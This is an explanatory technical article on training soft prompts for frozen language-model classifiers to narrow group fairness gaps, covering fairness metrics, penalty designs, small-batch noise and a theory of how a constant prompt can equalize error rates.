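# Soft prompt tuning to reduce group disparities in frozen language model classifiers

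## Soft prompts, frozen models and measures of group fairness

Soft prompt tuning adapts a language model to a task by training a short sequence of vectors and adding it to the model's input. The vectors take the place of written instructions, and the model's own weights do not change. Most people use the method to improve accuracy, but a smaller group of researchers uses it to improve fairness, by training the vectors so that a classifier's decision rates or error rates are similar across demographic groups.

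Moderation of online comments shows why reducing group disparities with a soft prompt could be useful. Filters for abusive language learn from past comments, in which some minorities are mentioned mostly as targets of abuse. *Fairness Reprogramming* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes filters that flag harmless texts merely because they mention gay people. Retraining can correct a filter, but it is expensive for a model with billions of parameters, and the filter's operator may not have the right to alter the underlying model. If it works, a soft prompt would be a much smaller intervention because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

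### How a language model classifies text

A language model gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Turning it into a classifier takes an instruction and a set of label words to compare. Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, wrap each comment in an instruction to output "Yes" if the comment is toxic and "No" otherwise. They then read off the scores $s$ of those two words, ignore all the others, and convert the pair into a probability with the softmax function:

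$$P(\text{toxic}) = \frac{e^{s_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{s_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{s_{\text{No}}}}$$

Suppose "Yes" scores 1.2 and "No" scores 2.0. The probability of toxicity, calculated from these scores without the model having to write an answer, is 0.31. This is below the cut-off of 0.5, so the comment stays up.

The label words depend on the task. For sentiment classification, *Using Soft-Prompt Tuning to Evaluate Bias in Large Language Models* (Tian, Emerson and colleagues, 2023) uses "positive", "negative" and "neutral". The input can also come from a table. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, 2024) converts each row into a line of text giving details such as a person's age, occupation and schooling, and compares the likelihoods of the tokens for the two possible labels.

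In a second method, Atwood and colleagues feed the model the same wrapped comment but use the activations of its last layer instead of the label words. These activations are the numbers the network computes just before it would score the next token. They fit a logistic regression on those numbers, using comments with known labels. This classifier needs training data, whereas the "Yes"/"No" comparison can run without any.

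Both routes produce a probability and apply a cut-off to it, and moving the cut-off changes how many people or comments from each group are misclassified. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, warn that raw label-word scores can fit a task badly and can shift with the phrasing of the prompt, so they refit the scores on labelled examples before using them.

### Training the prompt and nothing else

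A language model first looks up a vector for each token in a text, so a text of $n$ tokens becomes a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows of width $d$. A written prompt adds rows to this matrix. Each added row must be one of the vectors in the model's vocabulary, so improving a written prompt means searching through combinations of tokens.

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, dropped that restriction. Their prompt is a matrix $P$ of $l$ vectors of width $d$, whose entries can take any value. The input becomes $[P; X]$, a matrix of $l + n$ rows, which passes through the network like any other text. Training adjusts $P$ to raise

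$$\Pr_{\theta;P}(Y \mid [P; X])$$

where $Y$ is the correct label word and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Each training step runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the loss, works out how the loss would respond to small changes in $P$, and nudges $P$ accordingly. The weights $\theta$ stay put, which is what "frozen" means here. Once training ends, the same $l$ vectors accompany every input, whoever or whatever it concerns. (Zhang and colleagues put theirs after the text instead of before it and call it a "fairness trigger". The principle is the same.)

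The number of trained parameters is $l \times d$. BERT, a 2018 model still used in many fairness experiments, has 109,514,298 parameters and vectors 768 wide. Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, trained a 16-vector prompt on it. That prompt has 12,288 parameters, about 0.011% of the model's total. Cherepanova and colleagues used 50 vectors on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. At a width of 4,096, that makes 204,800 parameters, or roughly 0.003%.

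Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning on T5, a family of Google models, using a benchmark of eight English comprehension tasks. Small versions of T5 did clearly worse with a tuned prompt than with all their weights retrained, but the gap shrank as the models grew and was gone at 11 billion parameters. Most sizes needed a prompt of more than one vector, though going past 20 added little, while the largest model did well with one. Starting from the vectors of the label words worked better than starting from random numbers, except at the largest size, where it made no difference. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a survey of methods that train few parameters, also reports that prompt tuning becomes comparable with full retraining at around 10 billion parameters. BERT has about a hundredth as many, so a weak fairness result on BERT may partly reflect the model's size as well as the difficulty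 of the goal.

Soft prompts are also hard to interpret. When Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words closest to each trained vector, they found tight clusters of related words, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", but the prompts made little sense when read in order. An auditor therefore has to judge a soft prompt almost entirely by its effects, rather than by reading it like a written instruction.

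Three other methods also train a small number of parameters on top of a frozen model, and fairness studies often run them alongside prompt tuning:

- Prefix tuning, from Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, adds trainable vectors inside every layer, where the attention mechanism reads them as if they were extra tokens (294,912 parameters for a prefix of length 16 in BERT, by Xie and Lukasiewicz's count).
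- Adapters are small trainable modules between the frozen layers, each of which squeezes the layer's output down to a few dimensions, expands it again and adds the result back (304,320 parameters in the same comparison).
- LoRA, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to a frozen weight matrix, so that a layer computes $Wx + BAx$ in place of $Wx$.

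Lester and colleagues distinguish adapters, which change the function that the network applies to its input, from soft prompts, which change the input and leave the function alone. LoRA also changes the function, but it has a practical advantage over both methods. *BaLoRA* (2026) notes that $BA$ can be added into $W$ after training, so the model runs with no overhead, whereas a soft prompt lengthens every input for as long as it is in use.

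### What freezing saves and what it doesn't

The simplest reason to freeze a model is to save storage. Retraining all the weights produces a new copy of the model for each task, and Lester and colleagues report that each copy of their 11-billion-parameter T5 takes up 42 GiB. A five-vector prompt for the same model has 20,480 parameters, which would take up 80 KiB at four bytes each.

Because the prompt is part of the input, one frozen model can serve many tasks, and a single batch can hold a toxicity query with one prompt and a sentiment query with another. An operator could in principle use a fairness prompt for one product and not for another without changing the model. Zhang and colleagues add that retraining a large model is costly and needs plenty of data, and that customers who rent a model as a service often cannot retrain it.

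The frozen model differs between studies. Lester and colleagues freeze a general-purpose model, so the prompt alone must adapt it to the task. Zhang and colleagues first train BERT to detect toxicity and then freeze it, so the prompt only has to reduce the gap between groups.

Freezing saves much less on the training run itself. $P$ enters at the bottom of the network and the loss comes out at the top, so the chain rule has to pass through every layer in between. With $h_i$ for the output of layer $i$ and $N$ layers in all,

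$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial P} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_N}\cdot\frac{\partial h_N}{\partial h_{N-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_2}{\partial h_1}\cdot\frac{\partial h_1}{\partial P}$$

The frozen weights appear in all the middle factors. The computer never updates them, but it must hold them in memory along with the intermediate values from the forward pass. In *LST*, Sung, Cho and Bansal (2022) split those intermediate values into two parts of about equal size, one for updating weights and one for carrying the chain rule backwards. Prompt tuning, adapters and LoRA can shrink only the first part, so they can save at most about half of this memory. Sung and colleagues report that these methods cut training memory by at most about 30% in practice. They conclude that if a model is too big to retrain on a given GPU, these methods usually won't make it fit.

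*Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Low-Rank Activation Compression* (2025) reports the same pattern for LoRA on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, where gradients and optimizer data took less than 1 GB but the stored intermediate values stayed large. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) explains that the memory for these values grows with the product of batch size, text length, model width and depth. A soft prompt increases this memory slightly, since putting 50 vectors in front of a 200-token comment makes the sequence a quarter longer. Cherepanova and colleagues could fit batches of only 50 or 60 records on eight 32 GB GPUs. Such small batches are a problem for a fairness method because a batch of 50 may contain few members of the smaller group.

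Ordinary prompt tuning needs access to the model's weights during training and, afterwards, an input channel that accepts vectors instead of words. Companies that sell closed models generally offer neither. Xian and colleagues note that these companies' services return the output tokens and, at best, their log probabilities.

### Measuring a gap between groups

Let $\hat{Y}$ be the classifier's prediction, $Y$ the true label and $G$ the group, with 1 as the positive label. The positive label means "toxic" in comment moderation and "earns over $50,000" in income prediction, so a high rate of positive predictions harms a group in the first task and may favour it in the second.

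Demographic parity asks that each group receive the positive prediction at the same rate. For any two groups $a$ and $b$,

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b)$$

The true label does not appear, so one can measure parity on data that nobody has labelled. Cherepanova and colleagues chose it for that reason. (Xian and colleagues call it statistical parity.)

Equalized odds compares like with like, asking for equal rates among people or texts with the same true label:

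$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=a, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=b, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

The case $y=0$ gives equal false positive rates, and $y=1$ gives equal false negative rates. Many toxicity studies care mainly about the first, since a false positive there is a harmless comment that the filter takes down. The false positive rate gap is

$$\text{FPR}_a - \text{FPR}_b, \quad \text{where } \text{FPR}_g = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=g, Y=0)$$

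Atwood and colleagues treat equality of this one rate as their fairness goal and call it "equal opportunity" (EO). Zhang and colleagues, and Xian and colleagues, use "EO" to mean equalized odds.

Demographic parity and equalized odds can conflict. Suppose that in some dataset 30% of men and 10% of women earn over $50,000. A classifier that made no mistakes would satisfy equalized odds but miss demographic parity by 20 percentage points. To reach parity it would have to misclassify some people, so on data like these any method that achieves parity must lose some accuracy.

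Now take a filter that reads 1,000 harmless comments mentioning group A and flags 90 of them, and 1,000 harmless comments mentioning group B and flags 40. The false positive rates are 9% and 4%. The gap is 5 percentage points, and the ratio is 2.25. Researchers would report this one filter in quite different ways:

| Form of the measure | Used by | This filter | Perfect equality |
|---|---|---|---|
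| Largest absolute difference between groups | Xian and colleagues | 0.05 | 0 |
| Group's rate divided by a majority group's rate | Atwood and colleagues | 2.25 | 1 |
| Smallest rate divided by largest | Cherepanova and colleagues, for positive prediction rates | 0.44 | 1 |
| Group's rate minus the mean over groups | Tian and colleagues | +0.025 for A, −0.025 for B | 0 |
| Summed distances from the overall rate, averaged over both error types, with a minus sign | Zhang and colleagues | −0.025 | 0 |

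The second row takes B as the majority group. The last row assumes that the filter misses toxic comments equally often for both groups and that these 2,000 comments are the only harmless ones.

Published results on one measure cannot be converted to another without the underlying rates. For example, if a soft prompt halves both rates, so that the filter flags 45 and 20 comments, the difference falls from 5 points to 2.5, but the ratio is still 2.25 and a harmless comment about group A is still more than twice as likely to be removed. Zhang and colleagues' score is a sum over groups, so it tends to be worse for datasets with more groups. A filter that flags nothing has no gap on any of the difference measures, so a fairness figure means little without an accuracy figure next to it.

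Sample size also affects how precisely the gap can be measured. With 1,000 harmless comments per group, a 95% confidence interval around the 5-point gap runs from about 3 to 7 points. With 100 per group, it would run from about −2 to 12, too wide to rule out that the filter treats the groups alike.

Most of the experiments on soft prompts and group gaps draw on a handful of public datasets:

- Civil Comments holds public online comments with labels for toxicity and for the identity groups that each comment mentions (448,000 texts in the version that Zhang and colleagues use).
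- Adult holds records from the 1994 US Census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
- ACS draws newer records from the American Community Survey, with one task on income and another on public health coverage.
- German Credit describes customers of a German bank, each of whom the classifier must rate as a good or bad credit risk.
- BiasBios consists of short biographies, and the classifier must pick each person's occupation from 28.

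In the census, credit and biography data, group membership is an attribute of the person being classified, but in Civil Comments it depends on which groups the comment mentions. A comment that mentions Muslims counts towards the Muslim group regardless of who wrote it, and one that mentions two religions counts towards both.

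## How a soft prompt is trained to reduce group gaps

Ordinary prompt tuning adjusts the vectors to make the correct label words more likely, and nothing in that goal refers to groups. To narrow a gap, researchers add a fairness penalty to the training loss, a term that grows with the disparity between groups. Training then minimises

$$L(P) = L_{\text{task}}(P) + \lambda\, L_{\text{fair}}(P)$$

over the prompt $P$ alone. The task loss is usually cross-entropy, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts against accuracy.

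This sum is much older than soft prompts. *FairLangProc* (2025), a software package for fairness in language models, uses it for models whose weights change, and *fairret* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) is a general library of penalties built around it. Using a soft prompt changes only which numbers the training may adjust.

The penalty weight $\lambda$ has no natural scale, so a value that works in one setting is a poor guide to another. To reach similar levels of demographic parity on toxic comments, Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 when retraining BERT, 50 for a soft prompt and 1,000 for a prompt restricted to real vocabulary words. Researchers therefore usually train at several values and plot the trade-off curve.

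### One training step

Take an income classifier and a batch of 50 census records, 25 of men and 25 of women. Each record comes with a label and a group. One step of training runs as follows:

1. The computer runs all 50 records through the frozen model with the current prompt $P$, which gives $p_i$, the probability that person $i$ earns over $50,000.
2. It averages the cross-entropy over the batch. Say this comes to 0.48.
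3. It averages $p_i$ for men and for women. If the averages are 0.30 and 0.20, a penalty equal to the difference is 0.10, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the total loss is 0.53.
4. It nudges $P$ to lower this total, just as ordinary prompt tuning does with the task loss alone.

Training on the next batch starts from the updated prompt. For Llama, Cherepanova and colleagues used 1,000 records, batches of 50 and 20 passes through the data, so the prompt was updated 400 times.

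The penalty uses group labels only during training. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019) assume in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* that developers know the group for only some training examples and never at prediction time. Examples without a group label can still count towards the task loss.

Every person gets the same prompt, so training cannot simply lower the men's scores and raise the women's. The gradient of the gap is

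$$\frac{\partial (\bar p_{\text{men}} - \bar p_{\text{women}})}{\partial P} = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{i \in \text{men}} \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial P} \;-\; \frac{1}{25}\sum_{i \in \text{women}} \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial P}$$

If a change to $P$ raises both averages equally, the two sums cancel and the gap stays the same. Training can reduce the gap only where the frozen model responds differently to the two groups' records.

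Atwood and colleagues point to a related difficulty with written prompts: the model receives the instruction to be fair with each comment separately, but group fairness is a property of many decisions taken together, so a single decision can't be judged group-fair or unfair on its own. Training with a penalty partly avoids this problem because it measures the gap over a whole batch before changing the prompt, although the finished prompt still acts on one text at a time.

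### Penalising the difference in average scores

The penalty in the example is the one that Cherepanova and colleagues use. With $G$ for the group,

$$L_{\text{fair}} = \left|\,\Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid G = 0) - \Pr(\hat Y = 1 \mid G = 1)\,\right|$$

where each term is the average probability of the positive label among that group's members in the batch. It targets demographic parity and needs group labels but no true labels. (To target the false positive rate gap instead, one would average only over cases whose true label is negative, which does require true labels.)

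Cherepanova and colleagues had no true labels for the task loss either, so they used pseudo-labels, which are the same model's predictions before tuning. Training on these keeps the tuned classifier close to the original. But the pseudo-labels also contain the original group gap, so minimizing the task loss partly preserves the gap that the penalty is meant to remove.

The penalty compares average probabilities because training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with $P$, but the fairness measures compare yes/no decisions. Buyl and colleagues warn that comparing probabilities only approximates comparing decisions. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.4, while half of group B scores 0.1 and the other half 0.7. Both groups average 0.4, so the penalty is zero. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier gives the positive label to nobody in A and to half of B.

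Like any difference measure, the penalty also shrinks if the classifier lowers everyone's score in proportion. Buyl and colleagues avoid this by dividing each group's rate by the overall rate:

$$v_g = \left|\frac{\text{rate of group } g}{\text{overall rate}} - 1\right|$$

For equal-sized groups with averages of 0.30 and 0.20, $v_g$ is 0.2 for both, and halving every score leaves it at 0.2.

### Training against an adversary

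Zhang and colleagues measure disparity with a second network, the adversary, which tries to guess the group from the classifier's prediction. If it does better than chance, the prediction carries information about the group. Their penalty is

$$L_{\text{fair}} = \max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[-\text{CE}\big(G,\, d_\phi(\hat Y, Y)\big)\right]$$

where $d_\phi$ is the adversary, $\phi$ its weights and CE the cross-entropy of its guesses. Training the adversary raises this quantity and training the prompt lowers it. With two equal-sized groups the lowest possible value is −0.69 (minus the logarithm of 2), which means that the adversary is reduced to guessing.

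The adversary receives the true label $Y$ only when the goal is equalized odds. In the earlier example, 30% of men and 10% of women earn over $50,000, and the classifier makes no mistakes. If the groups are the same size, 75% of the people it labels as high earners are men, so an adversary that receives only the prediction can predict gender better than chance, even though the classifier satisfies equalized odds. If the adversary also receives the true label, the prediction adds no information about gender because it always matches that label.

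This penalty handles more than two groups without a new formula, but it makes training less predictable because the adversary changes as the prompt is trained. Prost and colleagues list instability among the drawbacks of adversarial methods. A poor score from the adversary is also ambiguous, since the predictions may carry no information about the group or the adversary may be too weak to find it.

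An adversary can also read the model's internal state. Hua, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *UP5*, do this for recommendation, where the model picks a film or an insurance product for a user. They freeze a recommendation model of about 110 million parameters and train what they call counterfactually fair prompts, one for each attribute a user may want ignored. The adversary reads the vectors that the encoder (the half of the model that processes the input) produces for the tokens identifying the user. The prompt is trained to minimise

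$$L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda L_{\text{dis}}$$

where $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the recommendation loss and $L_{\text{dis}}$ the adversary's error. The training alternates: it updates the prompt on this difference with the adversary fixed, and every 20 batches it updates the prompt on $L_{\text{rec}}$ alone and then the adversary with the prompt fixed.

On a dataset of film ratings, a classifier could predict a user's gender from the model's internal state with an AUC of 0.75 without the prompt and 0.54 with it. (AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The prompt also made the model less accurate. It ranked the right next film first in 26.8% of cases, down from 30.3%. Removing age or occupation instead of gender did not lower this percentage.

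If the whole internal state carried no information about the group, no output computed from it could carry any either, and demographic parity would follow. An adversary on the output constrains only the prediction, so the model can keep group information that it needs for accuracy or that never affects the decision. Removing all group information from the internal state can be stricter than equalized odds requires, because where groups differ in their true labels, information about the label is also information about the group. It is also not guaranteed to work in UP5, where the adversary receives only the user tokens. The decoder, which writes the recommendation, also receives tokens for films the user has watched, and group information could still reach the recommendation through them. Hua and colleagues measure fairness by how well a classifier can recover the attribute, so their figures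 are not directly comparable with a gap in error rates.

### Comparing whole score distributions

Comparing averages failed in the example where group A all scored 0.4 and group B split between 0.1 and 0.7. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) catches such cases by comparing the two sets of scores in full. It starts from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two scores are:

$$k(x, y) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-y)^2}{l^2}\right)$$

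This is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by the kernel length $l$. For $m$ scores $x_i$ from one group and $n$ scores $y_j$ from the other,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j)$$

The penalty adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity across groups. In the example, with $l = 0.1$, the similarity is 1 within A, 0.5 within B and almost 0 across groups, so the penalty is about 1.5 out of a possible 2. With this kernel and enough data, the penalty is zero only when the two distributions are identical (*Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, 2022). Groups with identical distributions have equal positive rates at every cut-off, which is useful if an operator later moves the cut-off.

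Prost and colleagues' method, MinDiff, applies this distance only to examples whose true label is negative, so it targets the false positive rate gap and needs true labels as well as group labels. An earlier version penalised the correlation between score and group. It did not remove the whole gap, and they suspect this is because it matched only the mean and variance of the scores. Their best results came with a kernel length $l$ between about 0.1 and 0.5, close to the spread of the scores, and accuracy dropped when $l$ was much smaller.

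Atwood and colleagues add the MinDiff term while fine-tuning a language-model classifier. Zhang and colleagues use MMD only in comparison methods that retrain BERT's weights, to check that an unstable adversary was not making those methods perform worse. The same formula would work for a soft prompt because it depends only on scores and labels.

### Pairing texts with group words swapped

*Co²PT* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) compares two versions of the same text instead of comparing groups. For each training text that contains a word such as "man" or "she", it makes a copy with the opposite word and trains the prompt so that the model represents both versions alike. For example, the representation of "The man is playing the piano" should end up close to that of "The woman is playing the piano". The prompt's vectors go into every layer of a frozen BERT, so Co²PT is a form of prefix tuning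 in the terms used here.

For text $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, let $z_i$ be the model's representation of the original joined to that of the prompt, and $z'_i$ the same for the swapped copy. The contrastive loss is

$$L_{\text{fair}} = -\log \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(z_i, z'_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,\text{sim}(z_i, z'_j)/\tau}}$$

where sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. The loss is low when a text is much closer to its own swapped copy than to the other copies in the batch. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences count. Suppose a text has similarity 0.9 with its own copy and 0.7 with each of 31 others. At $\tau = 0.05$, the value that Dong and colleagues chose, the fraction is 0.64 and the loss 0.45. At $\tau = 0.5$ the fraction is only 0.05, and in their tests this setting reduced bias less.

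Swapping words without the contrastive loss reduced the gap only slightly. On a test that compares similarity scores for sentences about men and sentences about women, adding swapped copies to the training data lowered the average difference from 0.321 to 0.291. With the full method, the average difference was 0.058.

This approach needs a list of word pairs but no group labels, although the task loss still needs true labels. Its goal differs from that of the other three penalties, because a classifier could treat both words in every pair identically and still have a large gap if groups differ in more than the words on the list. The list is also easy to get wrong. For example, a census record that gives a person's sex as female may also give her relationship as "Wife", and changing only the sex makes the record inconsistent.

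### Noise in small batches

A penalty calculated on a batch is an estimate, and often a poor one. Suppose 25% of each group truly receives the positive label. With 25 people per group, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{25} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{25}} \approx 0.12$$

or 12 percentage points. Gaps of 10 points or more would turn up regularly between groups that the classifier treats exactly alike.

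Probabilities are less noisy than yes/no decisions, because a score of 0.3 varies less than a decision that is 1 in 30% of cases. If the scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the gap falls to about 6 points. Even so, when the true gap is 5 points, the measured gap will have the wrong sign in roughly one batch in five. Minimizing its absolute value then pushes the prompt in the wrong direction, as strongly as in a batch where the sign is correct.

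Averaging over many steps removes only some of this noise. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves that sample estimates of its own penalty are biased, which suggests that gradients from small batches are biased too. The absolute difference is also biased. If there is no true gap and the standard error is 6 points, it averages nearly 5 points. Adding up gradients from several small batches before each update does not remove this bias, because each gradient still comes from an absolute value computed within a single batch.

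Larger batches help. Buyl and colleagues found that very small batches were mostly useless for computing their penalties, while penalties computed on batches of about 1,024 tracked the value on the full data. They used batches of 4,096 in their experiments. With 512 people per group, the standard error for yes/no decisions would be under 3 points. Cherepanova and colleagues used much smaller batches, so noise is a plausible reason for some of the sensitivity to settings that they report.

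A better-designed penalty may reduce the need for large batches. *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization* (2021) tests a penalty that did almost as well on the Adult data with batches of 4 as with the full dataset. However, that test used logistic regression, and training a soft prompt in a large network is a harder problem.

Balancing the batch by group helps, since with 45 men and 5 women the standard error in the calculation above rises from 12 points to 20. Cherepanova and colleagues instead balanced the labels, drawing positive and negative cases equally often, which can distort a demographic parity penalty. In a label-balanced batch, the perfect income classifier from the earlier example would have positive rates of about 63% and 31%, so its gap would grow from 20 points to 32. A penalty computed only on truly negative cases avoids this distortion.

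### Starting point, length and learning rate

Cherepanova and colleagues start their 50 vectors from the written task instructions, so training begins with a prompt that already works. Hua and colleagues start from random numbers. Zhang and colleagues require each vector to remain a weighted average of BERT's vocabulary vectors throughout training, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. This keeps the prompt within the range of inputs the model was trained on, but limits the prompts that training can find.

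Findings on prompt length are mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that one vector helped and five were enough. At a fixed $\lambda$ for demographic parity, going from five vectors to 20 cut accuracy from 91.7% to 89.0%. In Dong and colleagues' tests, bias was higher with 10 vectors per layer than with 20 or 50. Hua and colleagues found that longer prompts improved recommendations but hid the user's attributes less well. Length probably has to be tuned for each model and penalty.

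Learning rates vary even more. Zhang and colleagues use 0.1 for the prompt and 0.00001 for retraining BERT, and Dong and colleagues use 0.01 for their prompt. Cherepanova and colleagues use 0.0001 for Llama and 0.00001 for Mistral, and raise the rate gradually over the first three passes. Low rates make sense for a prompt that starts from working instructions, but with so few updates they may also leave it close to where it began.

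### When everyone gets the same answer

If a classifier gives everyone the same score, the score difference and MMD are zero because the groups' score distributions are identical, and an adversary can do no better than chance. Dividing by the overall rate does not help, because all the rates are still equal. But if all the texts in a batch of 32 had the same representation, the contrastive loss would be 3.5, far above the 0.45 in the earlier example.

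With the other three penalties, only the task loss discourages a filter that gives every comment the same score, and a large enough $\lambda$ outweighs it. If 11.3% of comments are toxic, as in Zhang and colleagues' data, a filter that gives every comment a toxicity score of 0.113 has a cross-entropy of 0.35 and no gap, so its total loss is 0.35. If a useful filter has a cross-entropy of 0.20 and a penalty of 0.05, its total loss is $0.20 + 0.05\lambda$, which is higher than the useless filter's once $\lambda$ exceeds about 3.

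Some of Zhang and colleagues' comparison runs, which retrained BERT against an adversary, probably stopped detecting toxicity. At high penalty weights, accuracy settled at 88.8% with a bias score of 0.000, and a filter that flags nothing would be right 88.7% of the time. The original BERT classifier scored about 92%, so accuracy differs by only three or four points between a working filter and one that flags nothing.

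Accuracy figures therefore need to be reported with the majority-class baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Atwood and colleagues report AUC, a useful alternative because a classifier that gives every comment the same score gets 0.5 however rare toxic comments are. Choosing which version of a prompt to keep requires the same caution. Zhang and colleagues keep the one with the best bias score on validation data, but on that criterion alone, no classifier can do better than one that gives everyone the same answer.

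## Why one prompt added to every input could narrow a gap

A soft prompt adds the same vectors to every text, whichever group the text is about. If a filter gives harmless comments about Muslims higher toxicity scores than harmless comments about Christians, it is not obvious how adding the same vectors to both could bring their scores closer together.

In some classifiers, adding the same prompt to every input couldn't narrow a gap. Logistic regression on word counts, for example, gives each word a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. Five extra words would add the same amount to every comment's total, so the difference between any two totals would stay the same. A language model, however, processes the added vectors together with the text, so their effect can depend on what the text contains. Zhang and colleagues propose one way this could happen, in which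 the prompt supplies false evidence about the group that is strong enough to outweigh the true evidence in the text.

### Making every text look like the same group

Their theory divides the features of a text (roughly, its words) into label features, which depend on whether the text is toxic, and group features, which depend on the group it concerns. "Idiot" might be a label feature and "mosque" a group feature. Group and label can still be correlated, for example if the training comments come from forums where people often attack one religion. A classifier trained on those comments learns to treat group features as evidence of toxicity, which produces the bias.

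The theory assumes that the classifier condenses each kind of feature into a probability distribution and then combines the two:

$$\hat Y = h\big(\Pr(Y \mid \text{label features}),\; \Pr(G \mid \text{group features})\big)$$

Here $h$ can be any continuous function. Now add one more group feature, $\delta$, to every text. Under some further conditions, Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$\text{MI}(\hat Y; G \mid Y) \to 0 \quad \text{as} \quad \Pr(G = g \mid \delta) \to 1$$

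MI stands for mutual information, which here measures how much the prediction helps in guessing the group among texts with the same true label. When it is zero, the classifier satisfies equalized odds. In words, if the added feature indicates group $g$ with near certainty, the predictions no longer give any information about the real group beyond what the true label gives.

Suppose two groups are equally common, and a text's words are 20 times as likely in texts about group $g$ as in texts about the other group. The probability that the text concerns $g$ is then 20/21, or 0.95. For a second text, whose words favor the other group by 20:1, the probability is 0.05. Now suppose both texts gain a feature that is 1,000 times as likely in texts about $g$. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1,000, to 20,000:1 for the first text and 50:1 for the second, so the probabilities become 0.99995 and 0.98.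 If the classifier adds a tenth of this probability to its toxicity score, the gap in scores due to the group words shrinks from 9 percentage points to 0.2.

The proof extends this example to any continuous $h$. A strong enough addition brings the group probability close to 1 for almost every text. Because $h$ is continuous, setting that probability to exactly 1 would hardly change the prediction. The prediction would then depend only on the label features, which are unrelated to the group among texts with the same true label. Some texts may contain evidence for another group that is too strong for the addition to overcome. For instance, if the odds are 10,000:1 against $g$, the same 1,000:1 addition raises the probability only to 0.09. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that such texts are rare.

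The theorem covers equalized odds but not demographic parity. If toxic comments are more common in one group, the label features still reflect that difference, and the rates of positive predictions will differ too.

It also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a filter that gives every comment the same score satisfies it. Logistic regression would end up as such a filter because it adds up evidence on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, odds of 20:1 and 1:20 are 6.0 units apart, and multiplying both by 1,000, to 20,000:1 and 50:1, leaves them 6.0 units apart. A group word strong enough to close the gap would have to push every comment's score to the same extreme. To be useful, the classifier has to respond to the group probability, which levels off near 1, rather than to the log odds, which keep rising.

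The choice of $g$ also affects accuracy. If the classifier associates $g$ with toxicity, making every comment look like a comment about $g$ raises all the scores. Most comments are harmless, so the task loss should push training towards a group with a weaker association.

### How well the assumptions fit real text

Many words are evidence of both the label and the group. A slur, for example, is evidence of both toxicity and the group, so a prompt cannot replace the group evidence without affecting the label evidence. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that features may be entangled in practice, but reply that trained prompts still supply false group information. This is true of the prompts they examined, but it doesn't show that the prediction becomes independent of the group.

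The proof also assumes that words are independent given the group, which is why the odds multiply. But a language model processes words in context, so it may treat "parish" at the end of a comment about Muslims as a sign that the comment compares two religions. The evidence for "Muslim" would then be as strong as before.

The theorem also assumes that each text belongs to exactly one group, so the group probabilities add up to 1 and raising one lowers the others. In Civil Comments, a comment can mention both Christians and Muslims, so evidence that it mentions one is not evidence that it leaves out the other. Of all the assumptions, this one probably fits the toxicity data worst. It fits census records better because each person has one recorded sex.

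The classifier must also never have seen the prompt in training. Otherwise, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it could learn to ignore the constant addition and rely on the real group words again. Freezing the model prevents this, but an operator who later retrained the classifier with the prompt attached might undo the effect.

Finally, $\delta$ in the theorem is a real feature with a known meaning, but a soft prompt usually falls between the embeddings of real words, and the classifier could respond to it in almost any way. The theorem is best seen as describing one way a prompt could work. Experiments are needed to show whether trained prompts work that way.

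### What a group classifier found in trained prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a separate classifier to identify which groups a text mentions. On ordinary comments it was very accurate, with an AUC above 0.99. They then gave it three trained prompts with no comment attached. All three consisted of real vocabulary words:

| Prompt | Christian | Muslim | Other religion |
|---|---|---|---|
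| "soto cc rib hebrew armenian" | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| "same diocesan bula rev proceedings" | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| "paul long course parish body" | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The probabilities don't add up to 1 because a text can mention more than one religion.

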